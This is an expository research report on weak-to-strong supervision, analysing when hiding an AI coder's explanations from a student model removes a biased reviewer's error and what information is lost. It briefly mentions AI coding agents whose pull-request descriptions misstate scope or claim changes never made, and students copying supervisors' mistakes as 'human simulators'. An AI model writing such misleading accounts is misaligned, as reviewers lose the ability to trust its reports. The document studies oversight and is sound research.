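# Hiding the supervisor's evidence from a student model: information lost and supervisor error removed

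## Why hide evidence from a student model?

Weak-to-strong supervision is the practice of training a capable machine-learning model, the student, on labels from a weaker supervisor, which may be a person or a smaller model. Developers of language models are already partly in this situation. They steer their models with ratings from people, and those ratings are useful only where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human rater could reliably judge whether the code is safe to run.

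To study the problem before such assistants exist, the same team (at OpenAI) used a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label fresh examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels alone. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to get a ceiling. The student nearly always beat its supervisor. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling on language tasks. On reward modelling (predicting which chatbot replies people prefer), students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

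### What the labels teach

Training on a supervisor's labels scores the student only on agreement with those labels. A student that predicts what the supervisor would say therefore scores as well as one that predicts the truth when the supervisor is right, and better when the supervisor is wrong.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named these two ways of answering in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and has an added component, the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People label the reporter's training examples after watching camera footage. A "direct translator" answers from what the AI has worked out about the vault. A "human simulator" answers with whatever a person would conclude from the footage, which will be wrong if somebody tampers with the camera. If the labellers make a consistent mistake,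 the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were sure only that very rare errors do no harm. If the direct translator needs 10,000 examples to learn, for instance, the error rate must be well below one in 10,000 to give that assurance. They still thought flawed labels were the more tractable part of the problem, because a reporter could become a human simulator even when trained on flawless ones. Proposals to keep a reporter from using the AI's knowledge of people already existed by then.

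Burns and colleagues found this kind of copying. Their students often agreed with the supervisor at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student has repeated the supervisor's mistake on at least 10%. Copying also got worse during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment, which requires true answers that a real developer wouldn't have, recovered about 5 more points of the gap on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained simply to fit unlimited supervisor labels would imitate the supervisor perfectly and do no better than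 it.

Real students don't copy their supervisors perfectly, for reasons that may not last. One reason is that labels are finite. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a linear model in which the student and the supervisor are equally expressive. The student still can't reproduce its supervisor exactly, because its solution can vary in only as many dimensions as there are labels. Surprisingly, larger students in the 2023 experiments also copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues found this only partly reassuring, because nothing in a large model's earlier training had taught it to imitate a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

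### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

How much harm the copying does depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. When a supervisor scores many cases of the same kind, some of the scatter in the scores is random error, which comes from haste or a misread line and has nothing to do with the case. A student trained on squared error (the penalty is the square of the miss) does best by predicting the average label for each kind of input, and random errors cancel in an average. If single scores scatter by 0.3 around their mean, the average of 100 independent scores is typically off by 0.03, and the average of 10,000 by 0.003.

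Systematic error depends on the input. If the supervisor scores a certain kind of input 0.2 too high, the average of 10,000 such scores is still 0.2 too high. The student can distinguish these inputs from others, so it learns to score them too high as well. With more data, it reproduces the error more closely.

Two equally accurate supervisors can differ greatly in how useful they are to a student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 when it can't represent the supervisor's large mistake and so drops it, but 6, worse than the supervisor's, when it can represent the mistake. Burns and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they planted different kinds of mistakes in their labels. Language models can also inherit mistakes from their labels. In *From Constitutions to Control*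 (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), standard reward models trained on preference labels with a gender bias largely replicated that bias.

A supervisor's error survives training when the student's input predicts it. Besides getting better labels, a less obvious remedy is to remove the part of the input that predicts the error. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, made the case for this with risk scores, which hospitals use to decide who needs care. When the labels are biased, a model with fewer inputs can predict the true outcome better than a model with all of them.

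### A reviewer who trusts explanations

This report uses one example throughout. An AI system writes changes to a program and explains what each change does and why it works. Each change also comes with the results of some automatic tests. A human reviewer scores each change from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. She is busy and doesn't read the code. She sees the test results but relies mostly on the explanation, and a confident explanation raises her score more than it should. Her team has thousands of these scores and wants to train a student model on them.

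The explanation misleads her because an AI can write a fluent account of code that doesn't work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) documents a milder version of this in real pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review), where AI-written descriptions misstated a change's scope or claimed changes the agent never made.

But the explanation is evidence as well. Only 1.7% of the pull requests in that study had severe mismatches, so a reader can usually learn something true from the description about what the code does, if not whether it works. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that better-structured descriptions went with faster reviews, and notes that this may be because the changes were simpler or the code was better. If so, good structure is evidence of good code, and discarding the description loses that evidence.

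Real reviewers may be warier than the one in the example. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they put more weight on their own reasoning than on tests or explanations when deciding whether to approve an AI-written change. The survey did not observe their actual reviews.

Five symbols cover the example:

- V, the view, is the test results. A restricted student sees only these.
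- W, the withheld evidence, is the explanation. The reviewer uses it and the restricted student never sees it.
- f, the truth function, is the share of changes that really are correct among all those with a given set of test results and a given explanation. Nobody could give a better score from V and W together.
- g, the supervisor function, is the reviewer's average score for those same changes.
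- e, the systematic error, is g − f. It is positive where she is too generous.

Each score the supervisor gives is f plus e plus random error. A full-view student, which sees both the tests and the explanation, learns g and becomes exactly as biased as she is if it has enough labels, because g is the average label for each input it can distinguish.

The restricted student can't tell apart two changes with the same test results, so it learns one number for both. Take the changes that fail a single test, and suppose that half of them come with a confident explanation and half with a hesitant one. The reviewer scores the confident half 0.2 too high and the hesitant half 0.2 too low. The full-view student learns both mistakes. To the restricted student the two halves look identical, the mistakes fall among them as if by coin toss, and the average comes out right. Nothing about the reviewer has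 changed. Her error is as systematic as ever to anyone who can read the explanations, and to a student who can't, it is noise. (Like other noise, it means that the student needs more labels.)

The same averaging also loses information. If changes with confident explanations really are correct more often, then f differs between the two halves, but the restricted student still gives them the same score.

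### When hiding the explanation is free

In an ideal case the student pays nothing for losing the explanation and sheds all of the reviewer's bias. This takes two conditions. The explanation must add nothing about the truth for someone who already knows the test results, so that f depends on V alone. And the test results must say nothing about the reviewer's error: among changes with the same results, whatever those results are, e must average to zero. Write E[ · | V] for the average over all changes that share the same V. Then the conditions are

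f = E[f | V]  and  E[e | V] = 0.

With enough labels, the restricted student learns E[g | V], which equals E[f | V] + E[e | V]. Under the two conditions, this sum equals f. A student trained only on a biased reviewer's scores would then score changes as accurately as the full evidence allows.

The zero-average requirement rules out even a constant error. If the reviewer scores every change 0.1 too high, test results don't predict her error, but the student still learns to score 0.1 too high. This bias is mild because it doesn't alter the ranking of the changes, and a few answers known to be correct would reveal it.

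*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) comes close to the ideal of an f that depends on V alone. The study took admissions officers' scores of applications to a master's program as the truth, then added an artificial bias in favour of men to make the labels. Isley, Gaebler and Goel argue that officers score an application almost entirely on things a rubric can list, such as grades, work history and the strength of the recommendation letters. A model that sees only the rubric items therefore loses very little information about the true score. It helps a good deal that the truth here is the officers' own score. Where the supervisor doesn't decide the truth, such as whether code works, nobody can determine it from the supervisor's rubric.

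It is also easy to hide the wrong thing and leave the error predictable. The same team tried removing names, pronouns and other marks of gender from the applications before passing them to a model. Given the full applications of a random man and a random woman, a model could identify which was which 99.6% of the time. With the stripped text, it could do so 81.2% of the time. The bias in the labels depended on gender, so a student that can predict gender from the stripped text can also learn the error. In the code example, the test results could make the error predictable. If the AI writes its most persuasive explanations for changes with thin test results, then thin results predict an over-generous reviewer, and the student learns to favour them without reading an explanation.

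### Hiding it from the reviewer instead

A team could also hide the explanation from the reviewer, but this is a different intervention because it changes the labels. She would score the work differently without the explanation, so both g and e would be new. A confident tone could no longer sway her, but her scores would also lose whatever she rightly took from the explanations. She would rely more on the tests and might misread them, for instance by trusting a clean pass from tests that barely touch the changed code. The team would also have to pay for a new round of reviewing.

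Hiding evidence from the student doesn't change the supervisor's scores, so it works on labels that already exist. In the admissions study, the officers had scored ordinary applications, and the researchers removed the names only from what the model received. Because the full-view and restricted students train on the same scores, any difference in their accuracy also has to come from the evidence hidden from one of them.

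## How much accuracy does a restricted student lose?

When a full-view student and a restricted student train on the same scores, the accuracy gap between them combines the gain from removing reviewer error with the loss from hiding information. To isolate the loss, suppose the reviewer makes no systematic errors, so g equals f. Hiding the explanation can then only reduce accuracy. With enough labels, the full-view student learns f, while the restricted student learns only E[f | V]. The information loss is how much worse E[f | V] predicts the truth than f does.

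The measured loss in accuracy depends on how the team scores predictions. Three scores are in common use, and they can give very different results for the same explanation.

### Three scores

Let Y be the truth about a single change: 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Under squared error, the restricted student's miss splits into two parts, Y − f and f − E[f | V]. Nobody could have predicted Y − f from the tests and the explanation together. It averages to zero for every combination of the two, so it is uncorrelated with f − E[f | V], and the average squares of the two parts simply add. The full-view student pays the penalty for Y − f as well. The extra penalty for the restricted student is therefore

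information loss (squared error) = E[(f − E[f | V])²] = E[Var(f | V)].

The accuracy a restricted student loses is the variance of f among changes with the same test results, averaged over all test results. Suppose that changes failing a single test are correct 70% of the time when the explanation is confident and 50% of the time when it is hesitant, with equal numbers of each. The restricted student can't see the explanation, so it predicts 0.6 for all of them. Each prediction is off from f by 0.1, so the student loses 0.01 in mean squared error on these changes.

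Log loss is the logarithm of one over the probability that the student gave to what turned out to be true. A student that predicts an 80% chance of correctness pays 0.32 bits if the change is correct and 2.32 bits if it isn't. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, give the lowest average log loss that any student can reach from a given input. It is the conditional entropy of Y, meaning the uncertainty about Y that remains once the input is known, written H(Y | V) for the tests alone and H(Y | V, W) for both. The difference is

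information loss (log loss) = H(Y | V) − H(Y | V, W) = I(Y; W | V).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | V) measures how much the explanation W reduces uncertainty about the truth Y for somebody who already knows the test results V.

Plain accuracy counts only verdicts. If a change is correct with probability p, the best verdict is "correct" when p is above one half and "faulty" when it is below. That verdict is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two. Writing p for E[f | V],

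information loss (accuracy) = E[min(p, 1 − p)] − E[min(f, 1 − f)].

None of the three losses can be negative, because a student that sees the explanation is free to ignore it.

### The code review in numbers

Suppose half of all changes are correct. The tests pass or fail each change, and they are right 80% of the time. Each change's explanation is either confident or hesitant, and taking confidence as a sign of correctness gives the right answer 60% of the time. Assume also that the tests and the explanations err independently. Among correct changes, those that fail the tests are no more likely than the others to have a hesitant explanation, and the same holds for faulty changes.

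Of 100 changes that pass the tests, 80 are correct and 20 are faulty. The explanation is confident for 48 of the correct changes and 8 of the faulty ones, so a change that passes with a confident explanation is correct 48 times in 56, or 86% of the time. One that passes with a hesitant explanation is correct 32 times in 44, or 73%. By the same arithmetic, a change that fails the tests is correct 27% of the time if its explanation is confident and 14% if it is hesitant.

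The restricted student predicts 80% for every passing change and 20% for every failing one. It is as accurate as the full-view student: both approve exactly the changes that pass the tests, and both are right 80% of the time. Its squared error is slightly higher, 0.160 against 0.156. Its log loss is 0.722 bits against 0.703, so hiding the explanation raises log loss by about 0.019 bits. This means the probability the full-view student gives to the actual outcome is about 1.3% higher than the restricted student's, comparing geometric averages.

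### Why the scores disagree

The explanation moves the estimate for a passing change from 80% up to 86% or down to 73%. It never moves the estimate across 50%, the threshold at which the verdict changes. Squared error and log loss improve whenever a probability becomes more precise, even if the verdict stays the same.

All three losses in fact have the same form. For each score there is a function G(p), the best average score available when the probability of correctness is p, with higher values better. The information loss is the average of G(f) minus the average of G(E[f | V]). For squared error, G(p) is −p(1 − p). For log loss it is minus the entropy of a p-to-(1 − p) gamble, and both of these functions curve everywhere, so any spread in f among changes with the same test results costs something. For accuracy, G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is two straight lines meeting in a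 corner at one half. Along a straight line, the average of the values equals the value at the average. Spread is therefore free until it straddles the corner. (The corner sits elsewhere if approving a faulty change is worse than rejecting a good one.)

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) comes close to singling out one of these scores as the right one on theoretical grounds. It measures the benefit of extra evidence as the drop in the best achievable loss, an idea that goes back to Morris DeGroot in 1962, and it imposes one requirement. Suppose a change can be correct, broken or badly broken, and the explanation doesn't help tell the last two apart. Merging those two into a single category should not increase the explanation's measured benefit. When the truth has three or more possible values, log loss is the only loss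 that meets this requirement (up to a constant multiplier), and the benefit is the mutual information. When the truth has only two values, any G that is convex and treats the two answers symmetrically meets it, so all three scores above qualify.

For a yes-or-no truth, the choice of score must depend on how the team uses the predictions. If the student only approves or rejects changes, accuracy is the score that matters and the explanation in the example is useless. If the team uses the probabilities to decide which changes a person should inspect, or combines them with later evidence, 0.019 bits is a small but real loss.

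The zero loss of accuracy also depends on how the tests' reliability is spread across changes. Suppose the tests settle the matter for 60% of changes and barely touch the changed code in the other 40%, where the odds are even. A student that sees only these tests is right on the 60% plus half of the 40%, which is still 80%. A student that also sees the explanations is right on 60% of the unsettled changes, which brings its total to 84%. Hiding the explanations now lowers accuracy by four points, yet the resulting increase in log loss is smaller than before, 0.012 bits instead of 0.019, because the explanations add information for only 40% of the changes.

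### A ceiling on the accuracy lost

Although the scores can disagree about which case is worse, a small loss in bits does limit the loss in accuracy. Sridharan and Kakade (2008), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-View Learning*, studied learners that have two sources of evidence about the same thing, such as the text of a web page and the links around it. Their lemma covers any loss that lies between 0 and 1, which includes the error rate. The best loss from V alone exceeds the best loss from V and W together by at most

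√I(Y; W | V),

where the information is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The proof compares the best restricted student with an imitator that sees only the test results. The imitator draws an explanation at random from those that usually accompany such results, then answers as the full-view student would. It does worse than the full-view student only because its made-up explanation has no connection with the truth about this particular change. If real explanations have little connection with the truth beyond what the tests already show, the imitator loses little accuracy. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds this loss by limiting how far the probability of any event can differ between two distributions, given their divergence. Here the divergence measures how much the odds of correctness shift when somebody learns the explanation, and its average over all changes is exactly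 I(Y; W | V). The best restricted student does at least as well as the imitator, so the same bound applies to it.

Pinsker's inequality gives a slightly lower ceiling, √(I/2). Sridharan and Kakade drop a factor of 2 when they apply it, but their lemma still holds because the loss lies between 0 and 1, which makes up for the missing factor.

In the code review, the information lost is 0.019 bits, or 0.013 nats, so the lower ceiling on the accuracy loss is 8 points, though the true loss was zero. The ceiling can also be nearly exact. If the tests are worthless and the explanation is still right 60% of the time, hiding the explanation lowers accuracy by 10 points, from 60% to 50%. The information lost is then 0.029 bits, or 0.0201 nats, which gives a ceiling of 10.03 points.

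Because of the square root, the bound is a weak guarantee in practice. If the explanation adds 0.01 nats, the bound still allows a loss of 7 points. To be sure from this bound alone that hiding the explanation lowers accuracy by at most one point, a team would have to show that the explanation adds no more than 0.0002 nats, which would take a great many examples.

Xu, Tao and Xu (2019), in *Multi-view Intact Space Learning*, apply the same argument to any number of sources, in a setting where no single source is sufficient. A learner that has some of the sources loses at most the square root of the information that the missing ones would add, and this limit falls with each source it gets back. A team could therefore hide only part of what the reviewer saw. For instance, it might hide the explanation but let the student see the code, which would probably leave much less for the explanation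 to add.

### Evidence that matters only in combination

Hiding the explanation can reduce the student's accuracy by more or less than one would expect from how well the explanation predicts correctness on its own.

Suppose every explanation contains only the test verdict, "all tests pass" or "some tests fail". The explanation alone is then right 80% of the time, as often as the tests are. But f depends only on V in this case, so hiding the explanation does not worsen any score.

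The opposite case is the exclusive-or, where the truth depends on whether two pieces of evidence differ. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, give the example of predicting whether two fair coins, tossed separately, show different faces. Seeing both coins gives the answer, but seeing only one doesn't help, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not.

Code review could produce something similar. Suppose that some changes deliberately alter what the program does, and that only the explanation mentions whether the AI has updated the tests to match. A correct change passes updated tests but fails old ones, which still check for the old behaviour. An incorrect change does the opposite. If updated and old tests are equally common, and half the changes in each case are correct, then neither the test result nor the remark about the tests is informative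 alone, but together they determine whether the change is correct. Hiding the explanation reduces the student's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

Gottwald and Braun use "synergy" for information that appears only when the sources are combined, and "redundancy" for information that each source supplies separately. Their framework works for any loss, and they stress that amounts of information don't add up like parts of a whole. How much information a source provides depends on what somebody already knows. In the original code-review numbers, the explanation provides 0.029 bits to somebody who has seen nothing and 0.019 bits to somebody who has seen the tests. In the exclusive-or case, it provides nothing to the first person and one bit to the second.

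The table gives the cost of hiding the explanation in each case, with the √(I/2) ceiling in the last column.

| Case | Accuracy lost (points) | Log loss added (bits) | Squared error added | Ceiling on accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 80% right on all changes, explanation 60% right | 0 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 8.0 |
| Tests settle 60% of changes and say nothing on the rest, explanation 60% right | 4 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 6.3 |
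| Tests worthless, explanation 60% right | 10 | 0.029 | 0.010 | 10.0 |
| Explanation repeats the tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth is the exclusive-or of the two | 50 | 1 | 0.25 | 58.9 |

Evaluating the explanation by itself can't separate these cases. The explanation would look equally good in the first three rows and useless in the last, where hiding it reduces accuracy the most. The relevant comparison is between a student that has only the tests and one that has both the tests and the explanation.

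### When removing the explanation damages the rest

So far, hiding W has meant leaving it out of the input. That is easy when the explanation has its own field. When the evidence is mixed into a longer text, or into the internal representation a neural network builds from its input, a team has to construct a new version of the input without W. A common method is to learn a representation from which nobody can predict W at all.

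This is a much stronger demand than leaving W out. An ideal representation would keep everything about the truth and nothing about W, but Zhao and colleagues point out that in general no such representation exists when the truth and W are related. Anything that predicts the truth well will then predict W a little too. Zhao and colleagues also chart how much accuracy is lost at each degree of removal.

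In the code-review example, the student loses accuracy if its verdicts must contain no information about the explanation. Tests pass for 56% of the changes with confident explanations and for 44% of those with hesitant ones, because confident explanations accompany correct code somewhat more often. To meet the requirement, the student has to approve both kinds equally often, for example by approving 50% of each. Out of every 100 changes with confident explanations, it must then reject 6 that pass the tests, and out of every 100 with hesitant ones, it must approve 6 that fail. The tests are correct for 86% of the changes whose verdicts the student reverses, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 76%. No other way of equalizing the approval rates gives higher accuracy. Leaving the explanation out of the input would not have reduced accuracy.

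### When the explanation adds nothing and still helps

The discussion above covers the best a student could do with unlimited labels. With limited labels, a student can lose accuracy even when the hidden evidence adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020) showed this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for models with more adjustable weights than training examples, as large neural networks often have.

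In such a model, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, so the outcome depends on which one the training method finds. For linear models, gradient descent (the usual training method) tends to find the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights. An extra feature changes which setting that is, and so changes what the model predicts about cases unlike any in its training data.

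In Khani and Liang's smallest example, the target is y = 2a + 2b, where a and b are visible features. The extra feature, s = a + αb for some fixed number α, adds no information because it can be computed from a and b. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

- Without s, the model needs a weight of 2 on a. Nothing in the data concerns b, so b gets a weight of 0.
- With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on a and 1 on s. That fits the example equally well, and the sum of squared weights is 2 instead of 4.

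Because s contains αb, the model with s now behaves as if it had put a weight of α on b, even though b never varied in its training data. The true weight is 2, and the model without s gives b a weight of 0. If α is 2, the model with s is exactly right after a single example. If α is −2, its weight is off by 4, while the model without s is off by only 2, so dropping s helps. The model with s does better whenever α is between 0 and 4.

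Khani and Liang's general result for linear models is similar. Dropping the extra feature hurts when its relation to the target has the same sign in the kinds of variation that the training data covered and in those it missed, provided that the model hasn't put more than twice the ideal weight on it. Because the effect depends on variation that the training data missed, knowing how the feature relates to the target isn't enough to predict it. They prove that dropping the feature can hurt even when it is statistically independent of the target in both the training and the test data.

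They then trained small models on three data sets and averaged the results over 50 runs. In the first, each input was two handwritten digits side by side. The target was the left digit, and the extra feature was the label of the right one, which matched the left 90% of the time. In the second, the model had to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and the extra feature was whether the person wore earrings. In the third, the task was to spot toxic comments, and the extra features were identity terms such as "gay" or "Chinese". Removing the extra features lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% on digits, from 83.5% to 82.5% on photographs and from 90.1% to 89.0% on comments.

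These losses are small on average, but accuracy rose or fell sharply for some groups. Accuracy on celebrities with both lipstick and earrings fell from 95.0% to 84.1%, while accuracy on those with earrings only rose from 33.3% to 59.1%. The digits are the clearest evidence for the mechanism, because the right-hand label can be read off the image anyway. In the photographs, earrings may provide some real information that a blurry face doesn't, so part of the drop may be ordinary information loss. Khani and Liang make the same point about the comments, some of which are toxic only in connection with particular groups.

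Hiding one feature can also make a model rely more on another. In a version of the regression with two extra features, removing one raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. In the photographs, removing hair colour made the model rely more on earrings. For the code review, this suggests that a student that can't see the explanation might put more weight on another equally superficial feature of the change, such as its size.

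Unlike information loss, this drop in accuracy should shrink as labels accumulate. The gap between the two digit models narrowed with more training examples. Khani and Liang also found a remedy that needs no additional labels. They had the model with the extra feature label a large pool of unlabelled examples, then trained the model without the feature on those labels and the original ones. This brought accuracy back to 92.7% on the digits and 83.2% on the photographs, but only to 89.6% on the comments. They treated their labels as correct. With a biased reviewer, the full-view student's labels would carry her bias, but a restricted student trained on enough of them would average it out to the same extent as when trained on her own scores, because it still couldn't see the explanations.

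It is hard to say how large the effect would be in a real student. Khani and Liang's proofs cover linear models, and their networks had 128 hidden units and were trained with only 1,000 labelled examples. A large language model has already had a great deal of training, which may have determined how it treats kinds of variation that the labels don't cover.

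## When is the error removed worth more than the information lost?

The information loss is easiest to measure when the reviewer makes no systematic errors, but then a team would have no reason to hide anything. When she does make systematic errors, the full-view student copies them, while the restricted student misses whatever the explanation reveals about the code. Under squared error and with unlimited labels, a few lines of algebra show which student does worse.

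### The break-even condition

Measure each student by how far its predictions fall from f. (Both students also miss Y − f, so it cancels out of the comparison.)

The full-view student learns g, so it is off by e on every input and its average squared miss is E[e²]. The reviewer's error on any one change is the sum of her average error on changes with the same test results, E[e | V], and a remainder that depends on the explanation. The remainder averages to zero for each set of test results, so the squares add:

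full-view student's error = E[(E[e | V])²] + E[Var(e | V)].

The restricted student learns E[f | V] + E[e | V]. It misses f − E[f | V] because it lacks the explanation, and it also carries the bias E[e | V], which it learned from the test results. These squares add for the same reason:

restricted student's error = E[Var(f | V)] + E[(E[e | V])²].

The term E[(E[e | V])²] is the residual supervisor error. Both students can see the test results that predict it, so both learn it, and it drops out of the difference:

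full-view error − restricted error = E[Var(e | V)] − E[Var(f | V)].

Hiding the explanation helps exactly when the reviewer's error varies more than the truth does among changes with the same test results. The variance of the error is the error removed, and the variance of the truth is the information lost.

In the earlier examples, changes that fail a single test are correct 70% of the time when the explanation is confident and 50% of the time when it is hesitant. The reviewer scores the confident half 0.2 too high and the hesitant half 0.2 too low. The full-view student therefore predicts 0.9 and 0.3, and its average squared error is 0.04, the variance of the reviewer's error. The restricted student predicts 0.6 for all of them, and its average squared error is 0.01, the variance of the true rates, so hiding the explanation removes three quarters of the error.

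The condition doesn't depend on how bad the reviewer is overall. If she also scores every change with thin tests 0.3 too high, her scores become much worse, but both students get worse by the same amount, because hiding can't remove an error that the test results predict. Both variances are averages over all test results, so hiding may help for changes that fail one test and hurt for changes that fail none.

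### The one-half rule

Both sides of the condition involve f, which the team doesn't know. Rewriting it in terms of the supervisor's scores leaves only one unknown. Because e = g − f,

Var(e | V) = Var(g | V) − 2 Cov(f, g | V) + Var(f | V),

where the covariance Cov(f, g | V) measures how far the truth and the reviewer's average score move together among changes with the same test results. Substituting this into the break-even condition removes Var(f | V):

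full-view error − restricted error = E[Var(g | V)] − 2 E[Cov(f, g | V)].

Now divide the average covariance by the average variance of g and call the ratio β:

β = E[Cov(f, g | V)] / E[Var(g | V)].

This is the within-view slope. It tells how much the truth rises, on average, when the supervisor's average score rises by one unit among inputs with the same V. In terms of the slope,

full-view error − restricted error = E[Var(g | V)] × (1 − 2β).

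If the supervisor's scores vary at all within a view, hiding the evidence helps when β is below one half and hurts when β is above it.

The threshold is one half because the two students sit at opposite extremes. Take two changes with the same test results, and suppose the reviewer scores one of them 0.2 higher than the other. The full-view student believes the whole difference. The restricted student believes none of it. If the true difference is 0.1, they are equally wrong, and if it is smaller, the restricted student is closer. (A student that believed exactly the fraction β would beat both, but it would have to know β.)

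For the changes that fail a single test, the reviewer's scores differ by 0.6 and the truth by 0.2, so β is one third. The variance of her scores is 0.09, and 0.09 × (1 − 2/3) gives the 0.03 gain found earlier.

Under this rule, a student can be better off seeing the evidence even when the supervisor overreacts to it considerably. In the earlier code-review example, a passing change is correct 86% of the time with a confident explanation and 73% with a hesitant one, a gap of 13 points. Hiding the explanation from the student helps only if the reviewer scores changes with confident explanations more than 26 points higher, or if she scores those with hesitant ones higher. If she scores the confident ones 20 points higher, she overstates the gap by about half, but her student is still better off seeing the explanations.

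The slope has to be calculated from g, the reviewer's average score for changes with a given V and W, because the full-view student learns g. Single scores also contain random error, which makes the slope look flatter. Suppose the truth is again 70% and 50%, and the reviewer's average scores are 0.75 and 0.45. The slope is two thirds, so hiding the explanation hurts. If her single scores also scatter by 0.3 around those averages, regressing the truth on them gives a slope of only 0.13, and a team that trusted that estimate would hide the explanation by mistake.

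The rule also needs the labels and the truth to be on the same scale. If the truth runs from 0 to 1 and a reviewer scores from 0 to 10, her slope would be tiny only because the scales differ, and dividing her scores by ten would fix it.

### Overrating a cue and reading it backwards

A linear example separates what a piece of evidence is worth from how much the supervisor overrates it. Let V summarize the tests and W rate how convincing the explanation is, where V and W are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The quality of a change, which here can be any number, is V + bW, and the supervisor's score is V + (b + c)W. The explanation deserves weight b, c is the supervisor's mistake about that weight, and the systematic error in the score is cW.

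The full-view student copies the supervisor and has a mean squared error of c². The restricted student can't see W, which averages to zero for every value of V, so it learns V and has a mean squared error of b².

| Weight W deserves (b) | Weight the supervisor gives W (b + c) | Full-view error (c²) | Restricted error (b²) | Within-view slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
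| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 3.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −1.50 |

The supervisor makes the same mistake (c = 0.5) in the top three rows. Hiding W removes nearly two thirds of the error when the correct weight on W is 0.3, but increases the error by 44% when the correct weight is 0.6. A team that knew the reviewer's bias but not the value of explanations couldn't tell which of these two situations it was in.

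For a single linear cue, hiding helps when c is larger than b in absolute value. This happens only when the supervisor either gives the cue more than twice the weight it deserves or reads it backwards, as in the bottom row, where convincing explanations go with slightly worse code. A supervisor who gives the cue too little weight is also biased, but hiding it makes the student worse, because the student goes from using the evidence too little to not using it at all.

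### When the tests predict the explanation

Independence between V and W is convenient but unlikely. Suppose they have correlation r, so that the tests give some idea of what the explanation is like. Given V, the average of W is now rV and its variance is 1 − r². The information loss shrinks to b²(1 − r²), since the restricted student can guess part of W. The error removed shrinks to c²(1 − r²) for the same reason. What remains of the supervisor's error, c²r², is residual and reaches the restricted student through the tests. The gain from hiding is

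(1 − r²)(c² − b²).

For b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the full-view student's error is 0.25 whatever r is. The restricted student's error depends on r.

| Correlation r | Information loss | Residual supervisor error | Restricted student's error | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

When the explanation and the tests have a correlation of 0.9, hiding the explanation loses negligible information. It also removes little of the supervisor's error, because the student rebuilds most of the explanation from the tests, and most of the error with it. The correlation changes the size of the gap between a student that sees the explanation and one that doesn't, but never which of them does better, because the explanation carries both the information and the error.

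The sign can change when they travel on different cues. An explanation has content, such as which inputs the change is meant to handle, and it has a tone. Suppose the truth is V + bW₁, where W₁ is the content, and the supervisor's error is cW₂, where W₂ is the tone. If the tests have correlation s with the content and r with the tone, the gain from hiding both is

c²(1 − r²) − b²(1 − s²).

If b and c are still 0.3 and 0.5 and the tests are unrelated to the content, hiding the explanation reduces the student's error by 0.16 when r = 0. The reduction falls to zero at r = 0.8, and at r = 0.9 hiding the explanation raises the student's error by about 0.04. Values of r this high occur when the AI writes its most confident explanations for changes with thin tests. The restricted student then picks up much of the supervisor's error from the tests, but it still loses the content.

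Leakage can also help the team. With b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, hiding the explanation hurts when the tests are unrelated to both its content and its tone. If the tests largely duplicate the content (s = 0.9) but are unrelated to the tone, hiding the explanation produces a gain of 0.18. A team should therefore assess separately how well the visible evidence predicts the useful and misleading parts of what it hides.

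### Opposite signs, and why noise is no excuse

The one-half rule follows from a theorem in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. The theorem compares a "complex" model, which predicts a proxy label from all the evidence, with a "simple" one that omits some of it, and judges both by the true outcome. The version published in 2024 gives an exact formula for the difference between their squared errors. In the symbols used here, it is

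E[Var(label | V)] − E[Var(label | V, W)] − 2 E[Cov(g, Y | V)].

The first two terms together equal E[Var(g | V)], because random scatter in the labels adds the same amount to both variances. The covariance of g with the outcome Y equals its covariance with f, since the unpredictable part of Y is unrelated to g. The formula therefore matches the one in the previous derivation. It requires only finite variances, not linear models or normal distributions.

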